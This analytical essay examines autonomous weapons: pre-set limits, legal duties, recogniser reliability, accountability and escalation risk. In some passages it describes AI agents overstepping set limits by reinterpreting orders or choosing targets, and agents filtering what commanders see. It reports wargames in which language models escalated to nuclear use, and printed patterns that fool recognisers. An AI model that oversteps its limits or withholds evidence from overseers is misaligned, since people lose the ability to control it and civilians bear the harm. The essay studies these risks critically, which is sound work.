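Conditions set in advance are the closest substitute for a person's final check before a strike. Nobody has a convincing formula for weighing lives against military advantage, but a condition can remove the need for one. If the munition may strike only when it detects nothing else within 50 metres, the commander has already decided to accept no foreseeable harm to people nearby, and the software only has to detect them. The drawback is that the condition will sometimes prevent a lawful attack, for instance because an abandoned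 lorry is nearby.

### Three kinds of control

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, examined how much such limits can achieve. It drew on a June 2019 workshop where experts worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. Some participants thought better technology would steadily reduce the control that users need. Others thought the law requires people to judge the context however good the machine becomes. Both groups accepted three kinds of control as a minimum.

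Control over the weapon covers the type of target, the area, the time, the effects of the warhead and any fail-safe. Control over the environment means using the weapon where there are no civilians, or keeping them out with barriers, warnings or an exclusion zone. Control through human supervision means someone can watch the weapon and step in.

An envelope consists mostly of limits set in advance. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that such limits are enough by themselves in most modern combat, and think the law seems to require supervision "in all but the most static and predictable" settings. They allow a narrow exception for weapons that attack objects, where controls on the weapon and its surroundings make it sufficiently certain that no protected person is at risk. If an enemy may jam the link, they would tighten those controls.

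Jamming prevents the unit from supervising the radar munition. The unit also has little control over the environment, because it can't put up a barrier on a road behind enemy lines. It can only choose surroundings that are already empty, by redrawing the square or waiting until the road is quiet.

The study gives good reasons for combining controls, but it doesn't show how much of each is enough, because its scenarios were discussion exercises that produced no measured error rates or time limits.

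### Duties that need current knowledge

The ICRC says that a commander must settle the lawfulness of every possible strike when activating the weapon. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, thinks this is impossible for one important duty, verifying the target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides that duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and establishing which individual person or object it is.

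Before launch, the commander can establish that this model of radar truck is a military objective and that the recogniser usually identifies it correctly, but nobody can yet identify the specific truck that will be attacked. Sari argues that the duty concerns the actual object under attack, so it can't be complete until someone or something identifies that object.

Proportionality has the same problem. The rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so the commander has to verify the target before weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. A commander who can't finish verifying the target at launch therefore can't finish that weighing either.

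If Sari is right about the timing, either Level 4 is unlawful even over an empty island, or software may carry out part of the verification. The second conclusion is more plausible, because warships' automatic guns already identify individual missiles. The ICRC could accept much of this, since it allows machines to perform technical tasks provided that people judge whether those tasks are sufficient for a lawful attack. The remaining dispute is whether matching a target to a profile is only a technical task, which is nearly true for a radar but not for a utility truck.

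The duty to cancel an attack is harder to satisfy in advance. It applies only once a problem "becomes apparent", and a problem can't become apparent to anyone if nobody is watching. A lawyer could conclude that the duty ends when the link fails, but this would reward a force for choosing not to monitor its attacks.

Boulanin and colleagues share the ICRC's view that an attack starts at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers anything in the area that fits its target profile. On this view, the forty minutes of searching are part of the attack, and the commander has to provide for cancellation throughout. On the rival view, the attack starts only when the weapon detects or selects a target, and at Level 4 no person is involved by then.

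Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group, lists "timely human judgement and action" and the potential for timely intervention as elements of meaningful human control. Operators cannot intervene once a munition's link is jammed. Whether their earlier judgement satisfies the other element depends on how old a judgement can be and still count as timely.

### Shells, cruise missiles and mines

Supporters of Level 4 reply that all long-range weapons strike after the last human decision. They argue that if a judgement made before launch is too old to count, then armies have been fighting without human judgement since they first used artillery.

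| Weapon | Time from decision to effect | What the person knows when deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | Often under a minute or two | The place and the time |
| Cruise missile fired at a building | An hour or more | The object, the place and the time |
| Radar munition out of contact | Up to forty minutes after it starts searching | The type of object, a square and a deadline |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Possibly years | The place, and roughly what will set it off |

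This is a good answer to anyone who objects only to the delay, but the comparison fails because people planning a cruise missile strike can know more about the target and its surroundings. Their information may be older than the munition commander's, but they know which building the missile will hit, so they can find out who uses it, what stands beside it and when the street is busy. The munition's commander would have to do the same for every place in the square where a radar might be.

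The munition has an advantage over older weapons such as shells because it can turn away if a bus has just arrived, provided that it was given a suitable condition and its software can recognise a bus. The human judgement may be forty minutes old, but the munition starts or stops the attack based on an image less than a second old.

Mines are the closest comparison, because the ICRC also counts them as autonomous weapons, but they offer less support for Level 4. Under the convention's 1996 protocol on mines, several rules that normally govern attacks apply when someone lays the mine. That supports the idea that people can make legal judgements in advance. But the protocol also requires at least nine in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. Most states later thought such limits too weak, which led to the 1997 ban.

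### How quickly an approval goes stale

Suppose a reconnaissance drone confirms that the marked square contains no civilians. After that, civilians enter at random at an average rate of 0.02 a minute, or one arrival every fifty minutes. Ignoring anyone who leaves again, the chance that nobody has entered after t minutes is

P = e^(−0.02t)

That gives 82% after 10 minutes and 45% after 40. If the commander will accept no more than a 5% chance that someone has entered, the approval must expire when P falls to 95%:

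t = −ln(0.95) / 0.02 ≈ 2.6 minutes

At 40 metres per second, the munition takes twelve and a half minutes to fly the 30 kilometres to the farmland, so an approval based on the situation at launch would expire before the munition arrived. The approval period should therefore start from the operator's last reliable view of the area. While the link works, the operator can keep renewing the approval from live video, as long as the video covers the whole square. Once the link drops, the munition has about two and a half minutes left to attack, regardless of how much of its forty minutes remains.

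A commander can extend that time by reducing the arrival rate. If people are equally likely to cross any part of the boundary, shrinking the square from 5 kilometres a side to 2 cuts the rate to 0.008 a minute, and the approval lasts 6.4 minutes. If the munition could instead detect nine in ten arrivals in the original square and call off its attack, the rate of unnoticed arrivals would fall to 0.002 a minute and the approval would last about 26 minutes. Without such a check, the approval would last the full forty minutes only if the rate were no higher than about 0.0013 a minute, or one arrival every thirteen hours. That rate might be realistic in a desert but not on farmland with a road through it.

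Real arrivals aren't random. Traffic picks up when a curfew ends, so a rate measured at two in the morning is no use at six.

The 5% is the chance that the square is no longer empty, which is much higher than the chance that someone gets hurt. If the warhead endangers people within 50 metres, a person at a random point in 25 square kilometres has roughly a one in 3,200 chance of being that close to the radar. The chance would be higher in practice because radar trucks and lorries both use roads. A commander who only has to keep expected harm low could justify a longer approval than a commander bound by the ICRC's proposed rule, which requires that no civilians be present. The order needs to specify whether the timer is meant to limit the risk that civilians are present or the risk that they are harmed.

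### When the envelope is only a goal

A simple program can check the limits described so far. Armed forces also want to give machines orders in ordinary language. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct uncrewed vehicles by describing the effects and constraints they want. A large language model is the obvious tool for turning such an order into tasks.

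Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that agents built on these models take over work that people assume they are still doing. Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, identifies four features that make agents useful in war and also displace human judgement:

- *Initiative:* the agent decides what to find out next and when to consult a person.
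- *Interpretation:* it works out what its instructions mean, including any instruction about when to consult a person.
- *Pursuit of goals:* it divides an order into smaller goals and changes their priority as events unfold.
- *Memory:* past events affect what it will accept as evidence. If shade from trees once changed a vehicle's apparent colour, it may proceed next time with less confidence in the match.

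Suppose a commander orders an agent to "silence the radar before three o'clock". The agent might attack the radar truck, its generator or the lorry bringing the generator's fuel. Each would be a reasonable reading of the order, but the lorry may be civilian. The commander has set the purpose and the deadline but left the agent to choose what to destroy. If the agent can also reinterpret its limits, it can in effect change its own envelope, which is Level 5.

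Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement must be a key part of the explanation for why a force hit one target and not another. Testing the agent before use doesn't meet this standard, she argues, because the agent's later choices put too much distance between the developers' intentions and the result. Human supervision doesn't meet the standard either, because people can't follow so many decisions in real time and would need another AI system to follow them instead.

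Davidovic's main concern is software agents that merge intelligence reports and manage a battle, often far from the weapon. She doesn't claim that such agents are already in wide use, and she knows of no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system made by Anduril, is built around one. But an agent like this could affect even a munition with strict limits, because if it chooses which reports the commander sees, it influences where the commander sets those limits. She compares a commander in this position to a prosecutor who signs charges against an innocent person because a police officer left out evidence of an alibi.

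The analogy is slightly too broad because it also covers human intelligence officers. They have always selected what commanders see, yet few people conclude that those commanders exercised no judgement. But investigators can question an officer about an omission and hold that officer responsible. The argument is therefore stronger against agents whose choices nobody can reconstruct than against filtering in general.

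The best reply to Davidovic is to let an agent pursue the goal but never interpret the limits. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, describe this approach for office software. In their example, an agent rebooking a business trip may hold a new fare by itself only if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra cost is below a cap. Otherwise, it must get approval or stop. Each action must pass separate checks on its meaning, evidence, method and authority.

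Like Oktenli, they warn that steps that are each permitted can be unacceptable in combination. A company may let one employee draft payments and approve payments, but not draft and approve the same one. A military version could forbid the software that nominates a target from also confirming it. Another useful test is to reword an order without changing its meaning and see whether the agent's permissions change. If they do, the agent's interpretation of the wording is setting the limits.

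Davidovic similarly recommends safeguards that no language model interprets. These would stop an agent from attacking outside the square, after the deadline or more than once, but they wouldn't explain its choice among the remaining targets. If the order allows only one model of radar truck in a small square, the agent has little choice and the commander's decisions explain most of the outcome. If the order allows "anything supporting the air defences", the agent's choices explain most of the outcome, even if the agent never crosses a boundary. Armesto and Kolb present a framework with proposed tests, so nobody yet knows how well it would work in a company, let alone in combat.

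### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that "meaningful human control" is the wrong aim for armed forces because it tends to require constant supervision through communication links that an enemy can attack. They would allow machines more initiative by extending mission command to them, with a person setting the purpose, the acceptable risk and the limits.

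S. Kate Devitt had introduced the term in 2023 with a more restrictive proposal. Devitt modelled it on the medical advance directive, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would similarly specify which actions a machine may take in a range of situations. This is close to a Level 4 envelope. Hepworth and colleagues give more weight to the commander's intent and expect the machine to use initiative when the plan fails.

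They illustrate this with a fictional unarmed vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without approval. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves it.

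Hepworth and colleagues describe this detour as exceeding the limits the commander had set, and a weapon that did the same would be operating at Level 5. Most people would still want the vehicle to take the detour, because the soldier needs surgery and it causes only a small delay and some extra wear. The radar munition would be doing the same if it kept hunting after its time had run out, or followed the truck beyond the square, because the commander surely wanted the radar destroyed. If it then hit the wrong vehicle, approval a few minutes later would not undo the harm.

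Meaningful human command is therefore a sensible model for navigation, rescue and supply, where initiative usually saves the mission and mistakes are often recoverable. For attacks, Devitt's version is safer. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, doesn't carry over to machines. They also imagine machines dividing a mission and delegating parts of it to other machines, which would make it even harder to trace a particular attack to a decision by the commander.

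### Who answers for a mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody can wage war justly unless someone can fairly be blamed for wrongful killings. He could find no such person when a sufficiently autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. The programmers may have warned that it would sometimes make choices they couldn't predict. The commander sent it into battle but didn't choose its victims. Punishing the machine would mean nothing, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compared the weapon to a child soldier, who can act beyond an adult's control without being fully responsible.

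Sparrow was thinking of machines that make decisions for reasons of their own, and the radar munition is much simpler. If it hits a lorry carrying a satellite dish, investigators can ask who approved the target profile, who drew the square across a road and who allowed forty minutes. Blaming any of these people isn't obviously unfair if they were careless.

Others reply to Sparrow by citing command responsibility, the doctrine that commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. So commanders can already be held liable for killings they neither carried out nor ordered. The doctrine doesn't fit a munition exactly, because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one.

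It is simpler to hold commanders responsible for their own decision to launch. The ICRC gives the example of someone who activates a weapon against military vehicles where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. That is an indiscriminate attack, whatever the weapon does next. Limits that are too loose can therefore be evidence against the person who set them.

Hepworth and colleagues go further and say that a chain of human responsibility always exists, because people make the decisions that lead to a weapon's use. Those decisions do help cause the outcome, but Sparrow asked who can fairly be blamed for it. An officer who approves a target based on evidence that an agent selected is part of the chain, but may have had no way of knowing what the agent left out.

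Even carefully set limits can lead to a death for which nobody is to blame. Testers may honestly report a 1% error rate, and a commander may limit the munition to a small area and a short time, but it may still hit the wrong truck. Artillery crews also make honest mistakes, and the law doesn't treat every one as a crime. But if the order was only to "silence the radar" and an agent decided that this included attacking a fuel truck, investigators may find that no person considered whether to attack trucks.

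## Can the machine be relied on when no one can correct it?

A commander who sets limits in advance also relies on the software to recognise what it finds within them. While the radar munition's link works, an operator may notice that the software has mistaken a lorry for a target and call off the dive. Once the link is lost, no one can correct that mistake, and the munition destroys the lorry.

Working at the edge also makes the mistake more likely. The recogniser has to fit on a small processor powered by the munition's battery. It will often face terrain and weather that weren't in its training images, and the enemy will try to fool it.

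A recogniser learns from labelled pictures, so it depends on those pictures resembling the ones it must classify later. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several ways this resemblance can break down. In a covariate shift, the pictures change, as when snow covers the farmland. In a concept shift, the pictures stay the same but the right answer changes, as it would if an army sold its old radar trucks to farmers. In a label shift, only the proportions change, as when real targets become rarer among the lookalikes.

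### Recognition in new surroundings

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested how well a network recognises vehicles in radar images, which aircraft can take at night and through cloud, when the surroundings change. The test used 97,375 images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained the network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on the same types in a city, a factory and woodland. It named the right type in 96.8% of fresh images from the training scenes, but in only 22.8% of images from the new scenes. Guessing would score 2.5%.

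The network had partly learned to recognize the ground instead of the vehicles. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles, a network trained on the remaining surroundings still scored 75.6% in the familiar scenes, but 6.9% in the new ones. Showing the network only the vehicle raised its score in the new scenes to 30.8%. An older collection of images of ten military vehicles has the same flaw. Networks now score about 99% on it, but the score was still 73.3% with the vehicles blanked out.

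The radar munition's task is easier than telling 40 vehicle types apart. It only has to decide whether something is a radar truck, so confusing two makes of van would do no harm. The 22.8% is a good reason to distrust a 97% score from familiar conditions, though it doesn't estimate how often the munition would be right.

Viewing angle also matters, because a munition may circle at a shallow angle and then dive steeply. Shaya trained one network only on images taken from 15 degrees below the horizontal. Its accuracy was 54.6% at 30 degrees, 41.0% at 45 and 22.4% at 60. Training on images from every angle would help, but an army may have few images of the enemy's newest equipment. Adding images for only some vehicle types can make the others harder to recognise. When most types had images from the test angle and a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no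 type had them. The network mostly mistook them for types with fuller training data. An unusual civilian lorry could therefore be in more danger from a recogniser trained on a large but incomplete set of images.

Bad weather makes vehicles harder to recognise in camera images. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO covered photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with increasing amounts of artificial rain, snow or solid bars. One mid-sized model recognised 81.0% of the clear pictures. With about 80% of the picture covered, its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points for bars, which leave whole pieces of the vehicle visible, and by 60.2 points for rain, whose scattered streaks interrupt every part of it.

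Small models did worse. One with 90 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, recognised 70.5% of clear pictures but averaged only about 39% across all types and amounts of cover. A model with 1.88 billion parameters scored 88.5% and 68%. Storing the larger model takes about 3.8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, about twenty times as much as the smaller one.

A more powerful processor would not solve everything, however. *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of software that spots landmines from drones and ground robots, found that larger models did not consistently keep more of their accuracy in new terrain than smaller ones. Shaya also tried a network already trained on about 180,000 radar images, and it relied on the background even more than the ordinary network did.

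Extra training on military pictures can greatly improve accuracy in clear conditions but barely help in snow. In one of van Woerden and colleagues' experiments, it raised accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%, but accuracy averaged over every amount of snow rose only from about 30% to 32%. A buyer who saw only the clear-weather scores would overestimate how well the weapon would work in snow. The snow was artificial and the researchers ran each test once, so the exact figures matter less than the large difference between the two gains.

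### Deceived sensors and misplaced confidence

An enemy can look for the conditions the recogniser handles worst. Lawfare describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight marines got past a system trained to recognise marines. Some somersaulted and some hid under a cardboard box. Presumably the system had learned what marines usually look like on the move, and these marines looked too different for it to recognise.

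Those marines made the system miss something. For a munition that nobody can recall, seeing a target that isn't there is worse. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that new surroundings can turn the first kind of failure into the second. It tested several models small enough to run on board, using printed patterns designed to mislead them. Against one, InternVL3-2B, the patterns succeeded 57.7% of the time in the surroundings they were designed for, nearly always by making it overlook an object. In unfamiliar street scenes they succeeded 35.4% of the time, but overlooked objects accounted for just 4.6 points of that. In the rest, about 31% of all trials compared with 1% in the original surroundings, the model put the object in the wrong place or mistook something else for it, and later software can't detect either error. Ordinary detectors, which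 look for a fixed list of objects, still failed mostly by missing things, which is a good argument for using this simpler kind in a weapon.

The gates that decide whether a munition may attack can't rely on the recogniser's confidence alone. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that averaging a radar detector's own confidence tends to overstate its performance when conditions change. More checks help only with faults that somebody thought to check for. When Zabolotnii (2026) ran a test with software agents in *Trust Is Not a Score*, a rule that required every check to pass still let through 35 of 79 planted faults.

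### Why most alarms can be false

A recogniser can perform as well as it did in testing and still be wrong most times it raises an alarm. *Recall* is the share of real targets it finds. *Precision*, the share of its alarms that are real targets, is what matters to anyone near the munition.

Take 1,000 objects in a search area, of which 10 are radar trucks. A recogniser that detects 95% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else will produce about 9.5 true alarms and 0.02 × 990 = 19.8 false ones. Only 32% of its alarms are right. In general,

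precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of objects that are real targets, r the recall and f the rate at which the recogniser wrongly flags other objects. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 34%, because nearly all the trouble comes from the 990 other objects. Halving f to 1%, as in the earlier example of vehicles in a town, would raise it to 49%.

The commander can often do more by changing the envelope than an engineer can by improving the software. The table uses the same recogniser throughout, and the numbers of objects are invented.

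| Envelope | Radar trucks | Other objects | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area | 10 | 990 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Road and villages left out | 8 | 190 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 67% |
| Only places where a receiver has recently detected radar signals | 6 | 24 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 92% |
| Road and villages left out, but the radars have driven away | 0 | 190 | 0 | 3.8 | 0% |

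Narrowing the envelope reduces the number of radars found from 9.5 to 5.7. Even then, 92% of attacks are correct, short of the 95% needed to break even if a wrong attack does twenty times as much harm as a correct one does good.

The last row is an extreme label shift. The recogniser and the vehicles are the same, but none of the objects is now a target. If the munition examines all 190, the chance that it flags at least one as a target is about 98%, assuming independent errors. A limit of one attack would keep the damage to one vehicle, but it would be the wrong vehicle. A narrow square therefore needs recent intelligence that a target is inside it.

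A second sensor can help as much as a smaller square, provided it makes different mistakes. If it had the same recall and false-alarm rate as the first, and its errors were independent, the two together would leave 9.0 true alarms and 0.4 false ones over the whole area, a precision of 96%. If it wrongly confirmed half of the first sensor's false alarms, precision would be only 48%. A receiver that detects radar transmissions works well with a camera because lorries don't emit them. The radar's crew can defeat this check by switching the radar off, but the munition would then fail to attack a real target rather than hit a lorry.

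### What tests can establish

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how testers should judge AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions. Testers must keep test data that the developers never see. This data must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples and should grow over time. Testers must also consider what happens when engineers shrink a model to fit different hardware, since a score from a large computer may not apply to the version on the munition. Separate trials must include attempts to deceive the system or corrupt the data it learns from.

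Testing continues after the weapon enters service. The manual requires testers to support monitoring, detect changes in the incoming data promptly, and help crews go back to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance drops. This suits a patrol boat that returns to port each week better than a loitering munition, which destroys itself out of contact, usually along with its sensor data.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much testing a low error rate requires. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below p once

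(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a mistake, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The result applies only to the conditions tested. Five kinds of terrain, four viewing angles and three kinds of weather make 60 combinations, so showing an error rate below 1% in each would take about 18,000 trials without a mistake. Testers can't fly 18,000 munitions, though they can run many of the trials on stored images.

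An envelope reduces the number of combinations of conditions that testers must cover. If the munition may attack only on one type of farmland, in clear weather and from two angles, they have two combinations to test. A monitor can withdraw the munition's permission to attack when fog arrives. Tests can therefore support Level 4 in a defined setting. At Level 5, nobody can list the combinations in advance, because the munition may change its area or its targets after testing. It might perform well in the new conditions, but the test results would give no reason to expect that.

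Shaya's network lost three-quarters of its accuracy when the scenery changed, so a machine's good record in one place may not show that it can be relied on in another. Armies do promote officers on a general record, without testing them everywhere they might serve, and trust their judgement to carry over. It usually does, because people bring a broad understanding of the world to a new place.

Agents built on language models are harder still to test, and the Pentagon's manual excludes generative AI until better methods exist. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined 240 testing practices, mostly from American, British and NATO documents, and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. Testers assume, for example, that they know a system's inputs, that repeated runs are comparable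 and that earlier results still apply. But an agent may choose its own sources, and its memory of one session can change how it behaves in the next.

In one example, an agent proposes two transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who samples one case of each type might try only the harmless one.

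Richard and colleagues still think that evidence could support some narrow claims. One is that a force can trust an agent within a bounded mission envelope, meaning only for a particular role in a particular context. They borrow the idea from self-driving cars, whose makers declare the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle and then draw test scenarios from that range. They admit that a battlefield is much harder to describe in advance than a road network, and that it contains an enemy working against the system. The study relies on public documents and a dozen interviews, and it infers most of the problems from how agents are built, without testing any.

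The analysis excludes ordinary recognisers, but the envelope should work better for the radar munition than for a planning agent. A square, a deadline and a target type are much easier to state than "support the campaign". In both cases, though, an enemy crew that knows the tested conditions will try to create different ones.

*Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) treats brittleness and vulnerability to deception as design problems that operators can't be expected to fix. It recommends that Congress require suppliers to demonstrate robustness and document known failures before they win a contract. That timing suits weapons at the edge because no operator can compensate for a bad design after launch. Commanders could also use the list of known failures to decide which conditions to exclude from the envelope.

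### The same mistake a hundred times

When a force buys a thousand munitions, they usually all run the same target-recognition software. If one misidentifies a certain lorry, the others probably will too.

The average error rate hides this. Let a force launch n munitions, each with a chance p of attacking the wrong object, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. The expected number of mistakes is np whatever the correlation, but the variance is

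np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If 100 munitions are launched together and each has a 1% error rate, the expected number of wrong attacks is one, whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are independent, ten or more will occur in about one such launch in ten million. If all the munitions make the same errors, 99 launches in 100 will have no wrong attacks and the other will have a hundred. Real weapons fall between these cases, because each munition sees different vehicles from different angles.

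Different recognisers can still rely on the same bad information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that American forces missed a note that one target was a school, and links the strike to failures in military databases. Any weapon using coordinates from the same database entry would have gone to the same building. Richard and colleagues describe a similar danger among software agents, where an error can gain authority each time one agent passes it to another.

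One advantage of identical software is that a single update can correct every copy. But the force first has to discover the fault, and it can't update munitions that are already out of contact. It would help to launch in small waves, with a reconnaissance flight to check the results of each wave before the next takes off. Mixing recognisers trained on different data would also help. Both make a surprise attack slower or more expensive, and a commander facing a hundred radars may not want to wait.

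### Escalation that nobody intended

A hundred mistaken attacks at the same moment could easily look deliberate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that automated systems and people can cause escalation by reacting to one another with incomplete information and little time, even if no AI decides to start a conflict.

A simple chain shows when this becomes dangerous. Suppose each attack leads the other side to make k attacks in return, on average, and each of those provokes k more. One mistaken attack then produces an expected total of

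1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

attacks if k is less than 1. The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. At 1 or above, only ammunition or a human decision stops the exchange. Limits on the number of attacks and the area help here, because a munition that may attack once inside one square can't answer retaliation. Automatic defences are riskier if they may fire at whatever fired at them.

Several experiments have tested how language models behave in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider, 2024) found that all five models studied showed some escalation, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. A more recent experiment, described in *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), set models against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model could announce its intentions publicly and then do something different,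 and it remembered what its opponent had done before. The models produced about 760,000 words of reasoning.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) scores the models' actions on a ladder where 450 marks the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Every model made nuclear threats. They used nuclear weapons less often, though they were often willing to use tactical ones. All-out war was rare. Claude never went above 850. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, but it had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and a rule that simulated accidents raised both to 1,000. No model chose even a symbolic concession when it was losing.

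Those two accidents show how much a result can depend on the game. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when language models also judge what happens in an open-ended wargame, the judging can cause escalation. Matlin would use such games to look for failures, but not to prove that a system is safe. League and Dawson (2026) answer "We Don't Know" in the title of *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, for which they ran a game with AI players between two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute.

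These experiments have little bearing on the radar munition, whose recogniser can't make threats or offer concessions. They matter more for agents that advise commanders or rank targets, such as Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026 to scan intelligence and present commanders with options. An agent that rarely recommends backing down could influence even a commander who personally approves every attack, so keeping weapons at Level 2 would not remove that risk.

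### Fast progress and the human standard

Supporters of more autonomy reply that recognisers are improving fast, and that the fair comparison is with people, who also make mistakes. Good evidence supports the first claim. In van Woerden and colleagues' test, a model from the original CLIP family, which OpenAI released in 2021, recognised 34.8% of the clear pictures. A newer model of similar size, which doesn't need a much bigger processor, recognised 70.5%. On pictures with rain, snow or other cover, average accuracy rose from about 21% to 39%.

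Networks have scored near 99% on the older military images for several years, but the best published result for ordinary image networks on the unfamiliar scenes in Shaya's test is 33.6%. Mary Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy fighter pilot, expects AI weapons to have the same reliability problems as self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), she still prefers rigorous testing to an outright ban, though she considers generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons.

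It is reasonable to judge the machine against human performance, since nobody requires a soldier to be perfect. A fair test would give both the same pictures, in the same weather and with the same time to decide, and would count the kinds of mistake as well as the number. A hundred people who are each wrong 1% of the time will seldom all attack the same lorry by mistake. If a hundred copies of one recogniser might, a force could reasonably demand a lower error rate from the machine. Separate evidence is needed on how often people make mistakes, particularly when they are tired or looking at a label that software has already supplied.

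Better recognition can also prevent mistakes without giving a weapon more authority. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Software could run these checks before launch, while there is still time for that review.

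## Does a person with a working link decide better?

Capping autonomy at Level 2 or Level 3 helps only if the person at the other end of the link catches the machine's mistakes. If the radar munition's operator sees a box labelled "radar" and presses "approve" every time, the munition is nominally at Level 2, but the software has chosen the target. This still isn't full autonomy (Level 5), because somebody is in contact with the weapon.

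People have made fatal mistakes both by misreading a machine that was right and by believing one that was wrong.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's formal investigation, which compared the crew's memories with recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapon-control system.

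Iran Air Flight 655 had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but a sailor reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Fogarty's team thought the sailor had probably left the identification equipment set to the airport's range after the airliner had moved on, and picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Crew members then reported that the airliner was descending toward the ship, although it was still climbing. An officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody answered the ship's radio warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

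Fogarty's team called the error "scenario fulfillment". Once the crew believed that an F-14 was attacking, they unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The team found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data.

The Vincennes case is strong evidence against assuming that a human decision is safer. But the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, so a person under less pressure could get it right. The equipment on the Vincennes made this harder, because its large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing and sailors had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display.

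The crew also had reason to fear waiting too long. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark had not fired in its defence.

### The Patriot batteries, 2003

In the Patriot accidents, the machine made the first mistake. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules were very broad because they covered missiles used worldwide, not just those Iraq might have.

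The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The equipment that identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

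On 2 April another Patriot battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a missile and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), officers had ordered the launchers to be made ready but hadn't ordered them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready it fired by itself.

In the first accident, at Level 2, the crew's approval added little because they had little information beyond the machine's classification. But the Tornado would have been no safer without them, since a Patriot in automatic mode would have acted on the same wrong classification. In the second, at Level 3, the supervisors did not realise what their order would set off.

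In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in thirty days. Because missiles were so rare, about four of every thirteen alarms would be false even if a classifier detected all nine missiles and mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

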